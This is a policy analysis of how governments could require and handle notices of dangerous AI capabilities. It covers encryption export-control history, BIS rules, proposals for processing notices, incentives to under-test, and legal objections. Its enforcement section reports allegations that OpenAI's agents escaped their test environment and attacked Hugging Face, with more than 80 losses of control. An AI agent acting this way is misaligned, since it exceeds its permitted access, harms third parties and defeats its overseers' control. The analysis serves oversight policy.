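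The self-classification report goes to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and to an address at the NSA, according to Thompson Hine's *Encryption Exports Annual Self-Classification Reports Due February 1, 2021*. Companies give each product's name (in 50 characters or less), model number and classification. According to BIS guidance, they list a product only once, in the report for the year they classified it. A company that classifies and exports a product on 2 January 2026 therefore has until 1 February 2027 to report it, almost 13 months later. Officials can use the report to check the company's classification, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

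A classification request works more like an early notice. Under the 2019 rules in LegalFix's *Section 740.17*, the exporter describes the encryption in detail and can generally start exporting 30 days after filing. Officials can't block the export by failing to answer, just as they can't block a new chemical plant that way. For some products, the exporter can ship to a list of favoured countries immediately after filing.

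The products that need a request include "network penetration tools", so BIS already receives advance notice of some software because of its ability to attack networks. A similar capability made Claude Mythos Preview worrying. However, the maker of a penetration tool knows what the tool was built to do, while the developer of a general-purpose model may discover such a capability only by testing.

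BIS has relaxed these duties in stages. In 2010 it replaced the 30-day review of most mass-market products with registration and an annual report (Federal Register, 2010). The March 2021 rule ended the annual report for most of them. It also let companies classify most mass-market components themselves, although Mondaq's *Commerce Reduces Requirements Relating to Mass Market Encryption Items* notes that some, including encryption chips, still need a request or a report. None of this changed the rules for products with non-standard encryption, according to Baker McKenzie.

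### How a licence became an email

In the early 1990s the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with weak keys, often of 40 bits, and publishing code online could require a licence because foreigners could download it. In 1994 the department let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code.

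Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled the next year that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. President Clinton then moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, but its rules still required a licence to put such code online.

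In May 1999, two of three appeals judges held in *Bernstein v. United States* that the licence requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that lets officials block speech in advance. They objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion, that there was no firm deadline for deciding an application, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

The decision never became a settled precedent. The court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, but in January 2000 Commerce changed the rules. Anyone could now publish encryption source code online if they emailed the government its internet address or a copy. A judge dismissed what was left of the case in 2003 because the government no longer posed a concrete threat to Bernstein. American software companies had also complained for years about losing sales to foreign rivals, so it is hard to say how much the courts influenced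 the rule change.

The email was a compromise. Programmers no longer had to wait for permission to publish, and the NSA, whose work includes breaking foreign codes, learned where to find new encryption. But officials could do little except read the code, because the author could publish it at once. If AI developers gave notice on the same terms, officials would learn about a dangerous model on the day of its release, and banks and hospitals would have no time to prepare.

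In 2021, after 21 years, BIS narrowed the requirement to non-standard encryption, which generally means proprietary or unpublished methods, according to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*. BIS expected the change to cut the number of emails by 80%, according to Wilson Sonsini. It probably lost little information, since an email about another program using a well-known method contains almost nothing new. An AI agency could apply the same principle by requiring notice of new capabilities, but not of every model that matches one already on the market. The history gives less guidance on whether such a duty would survive in court, because *Bernstein* concerned licensing, and a duty to notify raises the separate question of compelled speech.

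### Capabilities that no list covers yet

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 requires the government to keep looking for "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security but missing from existing control lists. Officials must consider whether other countries are developing a technology, whether controls would work, and how they would affect American research. They must also invite public comment. In November 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for comment on 14 broad categories, including AI and biotechnology, but the controls it has added since have mostly been narrow. One from 2021 covers software for DNA-assembly machines if the software can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequences.

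BIS also has a temporary category for items that deserve control but don't fit any entry on its control list. It used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images. Such a listing lapses after a year unless BIS extends it.

Neither procedure requires a company to tell BIS that it has invented something. Under the 2018 act, officials rely on public information, intelligence, reviews of foreign investment and an advisory committee to identify technologies to control. Once officials have listed a technology, exporters must classify later products of the same kind, but officials have to learn about the first one from other sources.

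In urgent cases, BIS can send an "is informed" letter, like the one it used to suspend Anthropic's models in June 2026. The letter can cover particular items, destinations or users that pose an unacceptable risk. In August 2022, BIS sent one to Nvidia about two advanced AI chips, the A100 and H100, and six weeks later it issued general rules on such exports. BIS doesn't normally publish these letters, and the public learned of Nvidia's because the company told its investors. BIS must know about a product before it can send a letter about it, and a capability notification would provide that kind of information.

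BIS has tried a less abrupt arrangement for chips. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), it created an exception in 2023 for certain less powerful AI chips going to China, which requires exporters to notify BIS at least 25 days before shipping. Officials then check, among other things, whether the buyer has military ties. A 25-day notice before an AI release would follow the same pattern, but testing a model could take the whole 25 days, whereas officials can check a chip against its data sheet.

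### The 2025 rule on model weights

The Biden administration extended export controls to AI models a week before it left office. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence, with exceptions, to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any country. Closed models are those whose weights have not been published. BIS argued that thieves could copy weights and send them anywhere instantly, so storing them even in an allied country carried some risk. It also wanted time to understand each generation of models before the weights spread worldwide.

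The control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* reports that BIS did not think any existing model met the definition. The rule also excluded closed models trained with fewer operations than the largest published model. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer have been controlled, even if it was much better at hacking.

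Exempting published weights created an odd incentive to publish them. A developer that could not get a licence for one foreign customer could have avoided needing one by releasing the weights to everyone. It would not have had to email BIS either, although programmers publishing encryption code had to do so until 2021.

The rule covered models trained abroad by foreigners if the training used chips subject to American controls, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). A Chinese company could therefore have needed an American licence to give its own model to another Chinese company in China. BIS would have found it very hard to detect such a transfer.

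American developers, by contrast, would often have had nothing to file. They could have kept controlled weights in their own data centres in most countries without a licence if they met security conditions. The exception in the rule required companies to send certifications to BIS for large quantities of chips, but not for weights.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before, the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS's head told enforcement staff to ignore it in the meantime (Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*). BIS said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and offended countries it placed in a second tier, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (2025). These complaints were mostly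 about the limits on chips, but the administration also dropped the control on weights before anyone had to comply with it.

### What replaced it

BIS took 18 months to replace the rule, and abandoned a draft on chip exports in March 2026. The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and formally removed the control on model weights without replacing it (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026). It restricts chips for data centres that provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.

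The limit equals about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, they would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the rule covers computing far below the scale of a frontier training run. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule, since BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The rule also requires monthly reports on some shipments to American-owned recipients in five countries. Those reports will help officials locate chips but will not describe the models that companies train on them.

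The rule's treatment of knowledge may matter more for AI law than its treatment of chips. Export regulations have long defined knowledge to include "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true, and officials may infer knowledge if a company deliberately avoids the facts. Under the November rule, BIS goes further and presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use if a foreign data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers.

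Representative Moran's bill could borrow the older definition. A developer that skipped a biological test because it feared the result would then have trouble claiming that it didn't know what its model could do. The definition would be less useful against a developer that had never thought of the test.

### When the model stays at home

BIS has run this system long enough to have trained staff, established forms and a record of enforcement. The 2018 act allows a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and wilful violators can go to prison. In 2014 Wind River Systems, an Intel subsidiary, agreed to pay $750,000 for unlicensed exports of encryption software, which it had voluntarily disclosed to BIS. BIS can also require independent checks. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)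 requires an outside laboratory to test certain AI chips before they go to China.

Export controls apply only to transfers to a foreign country or person. Suppose the 2025 rule had stayed in force and an American developer found on 1 March that its new model could break into hospital networks. The company used the model internally in Virginia, sold access to foreign customers over the internet from 1 June, and copied the weights to its own secure data centre in Singapore on 1 September. The rule would not have required a licence or notice on any of those dates. It placed no new restrictions on access over the internet, and its exception for American companies would have covered the copy in Singapore.

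Export law can apply within the United States. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national in a California office counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, and frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. But the 2025 rule exempted some permanent employees, and a company could avoid the requirement altogether by giving only Americans access to the weights. The duty would also depend on the nationality of the staff rather than on how dangerous the model is.

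Congress could borrow export law's classification and filing procedures without tying them to an export. A developer would classify each new model against a list of capabilities, file a request for the most serious ones and wait 30 days. The clock would start when the developer finished its tests or first used the model internally. The Bureau of Industry and Security would need a new statute to require this, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 mainly gives it power over exports.

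## What governments do with a notice

When an exporter files a classification request, trained BIS staff read it and follow a rule for what happens next. The US government has no settled procedure for a notice about a dangerous AI model. Officials would need to receive the notice securely, check that it was complete, test the claim, pass it to agencies that can defend against the threat, decide what to do, and tell the developer. Two proposals from 2024 describe how this could work.

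### Two designs for handling notices

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) draws on interviews with 66 experts and proposes a process loosely based on how security researchers report software flaws. A "finder", usually the developer but sometimes an outside tester, would report a dangerous capability to a government "coordinator". The coordinator would rank the report by urgency and send it to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the danger.

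Under the proposal, each kind of threat would have a lead agency, tentatively the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for cyberattacks, the Department of Health and Human Services for biological weapons and the Department of Homeland Security for chemical weapons. No existing agency clearly deals with models that act on their own, so the coordinator would handle those reports.

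The report would identify the model, list all the dual-use capability tests and their results, describe the safeguards, and state how much compute the developer used and where. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competing system.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) also proposes giving governments that technical information, for both current and planned models. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own, which would give companies a reason to take part.

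Training details could help officials predict how soon other companies will have the same capability, and so how long defenders have to prepare. But an official deciding whether to warn banks mainly needs to know what the model can do, so a report without training details seems better for a first notice. Sharing evidence of capabilities with competitors also has a drawback, because it shows them what is achievable. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, since a method for making a model safer may also reveal how to make it more capable. They do not settle when developers should report.

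The proposals also differ on who should receive the notices. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a single coordinator, so that a developer always knows whom to tell. It lists BIS, CISA, the Energy Department and the US AI Safety Institute (which became CAISI in 2025) as candidates. A related proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, recommends BIS. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised agencies might receive reports in their own fields. One argument for the institute was that companies would be more open with a body that did not regulate them. That argument has been weaker since June 2026, when CAISI's parent department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

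### From intake to a decision

CISA, the NSA and foreign partners already recommend a separate intake team for reports of software flaws that acknowledges each report within two to three business days, according to SecureWorld's *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure*. If an AI agency did the same, a developer that met the seven-day deadline in Representative Moran's bill would hear back within 12 days of its discovery. A standard form would make missing test results easier to spot.

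*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* suggests ranking reports by urgency with an adapted version of a system that CISA uses for software flaws. In CISA's system, reviewers answer questions such as how many people a flaw could affect and how easily someone could exploit it. Their answers lead to an instruction such as "Track", "Attend" or "Act" rather than a numerical score. An agency might keep watching a "Track" report, bring an "Attend" report to a supervisor, and have its leaders respond to an "Act" report immediately. Threats that could kill hundreds of people or more would go to the President and the National Security Council.

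The labels still depend on judgement. As the proposal points out, one official might use "high" for a capability expected to cause 10 deaths and another for one expected to cause 1,000. Several of the experts interviewed also worried about gradual change. If a developer reported five successive models, each slightly better at designing pathogens than the last, an official who compared each model only with the one before could mark all five "Track". Comparing each model with a fixed baseline would avoid this.

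Officials then have to check whether the claim is true, and some tests raise legal problems. Confirming that a model can explain how to make a controlled substance might involve making it, which could be a crime. A tester whose questions lead a model to work out nuclear secrets might also break secrecy laws. Government laboratories are better placed than companies to do this work, if they have the staff.

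Staffing can matter even more when evaluations have deadlines. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a mandatory CAISI evaluation before release, but a developer could release its model anyway if CAISI did not finish in time. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that such a requirement would be limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up.

### Capacity and powers

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill by Representative Obernolte would raise this to $20 million a year, though he thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million.

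Britain spends far more on its testing body, AISI, than the United States spends on CAISI. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million for AISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives AISI almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The two ratios imply roughly similar budgets for AISI if Transformer was using the $15 million figure for CAISI.

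*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes a coordinator's office that would sort and forward reports, with most of the testing done elsewhere. The office would have 15 staff and cost $8 million a year, including $6 million for staff. It would handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, which at the upper end is more than one a week for each employee. If CAISI took on this work without extra money, it would have to spend 80% of its $10 million budget on it.

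Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it easier to see what a model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified facilities. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

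By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, but no permanent leader. In April it lost a new director within days of hiring him, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that its findings will come under political pressure, while others think the link to the White House could bring it more influence and money.

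Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs good information security, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. CAISI has technical competence but little authority, and its independence is now in doubt. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June suspension, but that the results had little apparent influence on the decision.

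The agencies that receive notices have very different powers:

| Recipient | Demand more information | Test the model | Restrict the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Yes | Yes, including before release | Yes, through the European Commission |
| Cal OES (California) | No express power | No express power | No |
| CAISI (US) | By agreement | By agreement | No |
| Commerce Department (US) | Yes, through industrial surveys, within disputed limits | Through CAISI, by agreement | Did so in June 2026 through export controls, on disputed authority |

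The AI Office is the only one of these bodies with clear legal authority to impose a restriction in response to a notice. To use that authority well, it needs people who can judge whether a developer's tests are convincing, and it can draw on the 60 independent experts on its scientific panel. Cal OES would gain little from hiring its own model testers, because SB 53 gives them no right to test anything. It could still hire someone to read the summaries closely and ask companies about gaps, although the companies might not have to answer.

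### What happened after the warnings of 2026

The cyber example in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* closely resembles the Mythos case two years later. In the example, a developer finds during training that its model is much better at breaking into critical infrastructure, and tells the coordinator. CISA confirms the result and alerts the National Security Council. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws. When an adversary builds a similar model a year later, its attacks have little effect because of these fixes.

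In April 2026 Anthropic briefed senior officials, including some at CISA and CAISI, on Mythos Preview's uses in attack and defence, according to Defense One (2026). Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reported that the company had privately warned top officials about large-scale cyberattacks. But Anthropic organised the main protective step itself by giving its roughly 50 partners early access to the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June. After working for several weeks with its partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic then added about 150 organisations.

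This is good evidence that early knowledge of a capability can help defenders, but weaker evidence for notifying governments. Anthropic could have given its partners access without telling any official, and it has not explained what the government contributed. Finding a flaw also doesn't protect anyone until someone repairs it. Figures on how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners fixed, and how quickly, would better measure how much the programme helped.

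CISA, the agency responsible for civilian cyber defence, may not have had access to the model. The Slop's *The hackers got in on day one*, a weak source that relays reporting by Axios, claims that CISA was not among the organisations that did. If so, CISA knew of the danger but could not search government systems with the model that had revealed it.

California's government issued its own warning about Claude Mythos on 28 April, three weeks after Anthropic publicly announced the model. The bulletin, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), wrongly says that the model was released to partners on 14 April, a week after Anthropic had announced that release. The error suggests that the state was relying on public information and had not received an early notice.

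GPT-5.6 is a clearer example of officials acting on what a developer told them. OpenAI previewed the model to the government in June, then delayed the wider launch at officials' request. In principle, the delay gave defenders time to prepare, but there appears to be no public account of how they used it, so it is unclear whether the delay helped.

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month was a much stronger response, but it followed a report by Amazon researchers about weak safeguards, not a developer's notice. Anthropic complained that it received only verbal evidence, which would have made the problem harder to fix and the decision harder to challenge. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users then complained of blocked answers to basic biology questions and new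 limits on coding. The benefit may have been small, since Anthropic found that other models could produce the same exploit.

Britain's AISI seems to have given developers more useful feedback than CAISI. Transformer notes that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI, though CAISI may have reported its findings privately. AISI's work shows that government testers can tell a developer about specific problems to fix without power over the release.

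No public case shows that a capability notice to a government prevented an attack. Such a case would be hard to recognise, because a successful warning may leave no visible evidence and officials may keep the details secret. Officials could still publish when a notice arrived, whom they warned and how long that took.

### The danger of the file itself

A thief who obtained a collection of notices would learn which models are worth stealing and what they can do. In June, President Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for AI-related software flaws and threats. The Congressional Research Service sees a similar risk there, since holding sensitive model details and threat data together in federal systems could attract hackers. The Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

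Each additional recipient of a notice makes a leak more likely. Under *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a report on biological weapons could go to as many as 16 offices besides the lead department. If, for illustration, each office had an independent 1% chance of leaking the report in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% with 16 offices and about 3% with three. A coordinator might therefore send the full report to a few offices and a short warning to the rest.

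Governments could also misuse the notices. An intelligence agency could use a notice meant to show CISA which systems need protection to find systems to attack. *IC Technology & Surveillance* (2026), an anonymous digest, reports that Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expected a debate over whether to disclose flaws found by Mythos Preview to software makers or keep them for offensive use. Moran's bill places limits on using reports to regulate developers but allows the Commerce Department to share them with intelligence services. As one safeguard, developers could leave individual software flaws out of the notice and report them directly to the companies that can fix them.

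Agencies can already control sensitive documents by labeling them under the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how widely recipients may share each one. California's bulletin on Mythos was marked "TLP: CLEAR", so anyone may read it. Kolt and colleagues propose letting developers send details of dangerous capabilities to only some agencies, and removing company names from certain reports before other developers and outside experts see them. They admit that readers might still identify a company from the tests it ran.

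Strict limits can also keep a warning from the people who need it. A hospital's security team usually can't read a classified report, so someone has to write a version that describes what to protect without revealing how the model would attack. Khan argues that the government still lacks usable arrangements for the necessary security clearances and data sharing, and that passing information on may be much harder than collecting it.

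Secrecy also makes it hard for the public to judge how well the system works. In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter to two White House officials and asked them to allow publication where possible (Office of Senator Budd (2026)). Governments have good reason to withhold a working exploit or the steps for making a pathogen, but less reason to withhold the number of notices received, the general types of threat, or how long officials took to respond.

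Khan proposes a compromise for companies' reports in which the public would see a redacted version, a regulator would hold the full one, and an adjudicator would settle disputes over what the company had removed. The same arrangement could apply to the government's assessments, with a congressional committee or an inspector general checking the full version. Outsiders would still have to trust whoever did the checking, but an agency would find it harder to use security as an excuse to hide a warning it had ignored.

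## Under-reporting, enforcement and legal objections

If a law requires a developer to report what it knows, the developer can avoid the duty by not finding out whether its model is dangerous. It can skip a test, or run the test with weak prompts and a small token budget. It can also discuss an awkward result without writing it down. Officials can act only on the notices they receive, and when they receive none, they can't tell whether the model is safe or the developer avoided reporting.

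### The price of honesty

Suppose a law required developers to report any dangerous capability they knew of, with the same maximum penalty as California's SB 53, $1 million per violation. The other figures here are assumptions. Thorough testing costs $2 million and has a 20% chance of finding a reportable capability. If the developer reports it, officials ask for a delay that costs the developer $30 million in sales. If the developer hides it, the government has a 10% chance of finding out and imposes the full fine if it does.

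| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Test and report | $2 million + 20% × $30 million | $8 million |
| Test and conceal | $2 million + 20% × 10% × $1 million | $2.02 million |
| Do not test | No finding, so no duty | $0 |

Once the developer has found a dangerous capability, reporting it costs $30 million and hiding it costs an expected $100,000. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $300 million before reporting became cheaper. A notice 85 days late could cost $170 million under Representative Moran's bill, but the expected cost at that chance of detection is only $17 million.

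A larger fine for concealment doesn't address the case in the last row, and it makes testing riskier for a developer that might be tempted to conceal. The law would also need a penalty for not testing. If officials had a 50% chance of noticing a missing test, that penalty would have to exceed $16 million to make honest testing the cheaper choice. The law would still need the $300 million fine, because otherwise the developer would run the test and hide the result.

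The calculation leaves out several reasons to test. A developer wants to know what it can sell, and it may fear lawsuits or the harm itself. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for weeks and published the model's Critical rating, though no federal law required it to. The incentive not to test probably matters most for companies with less reputation to protect, and for extra tests that a careful company could reasonably skip.

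Under-reporting can happen without anyone deciding to cheat. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. The case shows that deliberate ignorance can coexist with safety paperwork for years, though it can't show how common this is in AI companies.

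Weak monitoring has a similar effect. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their test environment in the weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If that is right, a deadline that runs from actual knowledge would have started only when Hugging Face contacted the company.

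### Do developers keep their testing promises?

There is little public evidence on under-reporting, and much of it concerns what companies publish. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, the document that describes a model's tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card because it said the model was not a frontier model. Both companies may have done all the testing they had promised, but outsiders could not check this when the models were released.

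The 2026 allegations are more serious. A watchdog accused OpenAI of skipping promised safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan reported that the company disputed this. California now claims that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept running experiments despite evidence that its security was too weak. No court has ruled on either claim. Some developers could also test weakly without breaking any promise, since five of the twelve policies METR compared contained no commitment to bring out a model's full abilities.

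### Six remedies and their costs

A duty to test addresses the problem directly, and the EU's AI Act already has one for models with systemic risk. But lawmakers must either name the tests, which soon become outdated, or require something like "adequate" testing and argue later about what that means. In the United States, negligence law may provide part of the answer. Kierans and colleagues describe a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio. Tugboats commonly went without one, but the court held the owner responsible because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo. A court could similarly fault a developer for omitting an affordable biological test, even if its competitors also omitted it. But such a case usually can't begin until somebody has been harmed, which is too late for a system of early notice.

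If a reporting duty is triggered by training compute or a calendar date, rather than by a finding, a developer cannot avoid filing by not testing its models. However, the reports are less informative, and many concern harmless models. A law could make them more useful by requiring a senior officer to list the tests the company ran and those it chose not to run. Officials could then ask about the skipped tests even when every result was reassuring.

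Outside audits make it harder for developers to omit or misdescribe a test. Illinois will require annual compliance audits from 2028. An auditor who only reads documents can't find a result that nobody recorded, so the law also has to say which records a company must keep. Auditors who test the model themselves can find more, but they need access to it, which gives thieves another way to steal the weights. Developers also usually choose and pay their auditors.

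Employees may know about a test that management cancelled. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone accused of wrongdoing, which makes it harder for executives to say later that they didn't know.

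The protection is narrow, however. An engineer outside the safety team who sees an alarming result may not be covered, though other California laws also protect whistleblowers. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), relief under SB 53 is limited to injunctions and attorneys' fees. That would do little to compensate someone for losing a career in a small industry. If no law or company policy requires a test, an employee who reports that the company skipped it may not be reporting a violation.

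Government testing depends least on the developer's honesty, but it requires expert staff and enough computing power, and it works only for models that officials know about. A fixed date for handing over each model would prevent the developer from waiting for its own test results before deciding whether to submit it.

Protecting people who report in good faith makes reporting less costly. Suppose a ban on using reports against the developer cut the expected cost of reporting from $30 million to $5 million. Honest testing would then cost $3 million instead of $8 million, and the fine needed to deter concealment would fall from $300 million to $50 million. However, a reckless company might use its own report to avoid liability. Moran's bill limits this risk by leaving ordinary test logs available as evidence, but a cautious lawyer may then advise the company to keep fewer of them.

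A workable law probably needs several of these measures. Duties to test and to keep records come first, because without them auditors and whistleblowers have little evidence to cite.

### Small fines and large companies

In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The table compares the penalties with that figure.

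| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher | 3% ($600 million) |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 0.0001% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | $2 million per day | 0.01% per day |

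A company with that revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. For the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, with revenue just over $500 million, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Of the laws in force, only the AI Act has a fine large enough to affect the earlier calculation, and the European Commission would still have to discover and prove the violation.

Private parties can't sue over noncompliance with SB 53, as National Law Review notes, so only the attorney general can collect the penalty. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a fine under SB 53 or of an EU fine for a missing notice.

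California's main enforcement action so far, its complaint against OpenAI, uses older laws. The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes, not SB 53. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. Penalties can add up because a court can count one misleading statement as many violations under these laws. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation. The state also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

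The case also shows that a government may learn little even with a subpoena. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state did obtain one admission, that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report those episodes as losses of control only if they had killed or injured someone. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the attorney general's office still lacked answers to detailed questions when it sued. OpenAI replied that it had published technical and independent reports and engaged constructively with the office.

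Others have asked courts to slow AI development. Florida's attorney general sought an order stopping OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversees it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. On 12 November a coalition of online-safety and consumer groups sued five leading AI companies to halt further development (LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026)). Neither case would create a notification system, though a court-appointed overseer could learn much of what a notice would contain.

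### Can the government compel a company to speak?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it. Judges are generally stricter with laws that compel opinions than with laws that compel statements of commercial fact. A duty to publish also raises somewhat different questions from a duty to tell an agency in confidence.

The closest recent legal test of a publication requirement is a challenge to another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025, and in early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces his reasoning that the summaries are commercial speech because they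 help the public decide whether to use a model. At the appeal hearing on 18 November, the judges appeared sceptical of xAI's challenge and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, 2026, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*).

This reasoning supports SB 53's public transparency reports quite well, but it is weaker support for the confidential summaries, which customers don't read. California could argue instead that a confidential report doesn't force a company to say anything to the public, and that governments have long required private filings from taxpayers, banks and chemical plants.

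Confidentiality isn't a complete defence, though. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked a requirement that online businesses write reports assessing how their services might expose children to harmful material. The businesses had to give these reports to the attorney general on request, not to the public. The court still treated the requirement as compelled speech, because it made companies give opinions about harmful content. A state defending SB 53 would reply that breaking into a test network is conduct by a product and has nothing to do with whether someone's words are harmful. That argument would be stronger for reporting a test score than for reporting a company's view of catastrophic risk.

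A November 2026 decision on climate reporting supports the same conclusion. The Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). If judges apply that distinction to AI, a duty to report the test, the score and the date should be easier to defend than a duty to provide a forecast. The part of Moran's bill most open to challenge would be the requirement to report "suspected implications" for national security. The government could still argue that preventing attacks on hospitals justifies requiring an opinion, and courts often give national security considerable weight.

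### Trade secrets, vague wording and self-incrimination

xAI also called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), and argued that its datasets are valuable precisely because they are not public. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property. Bernal was not persuaded at this early stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that xAI had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals". A company that could name a particular secret and show what its exposure would cost might do better.

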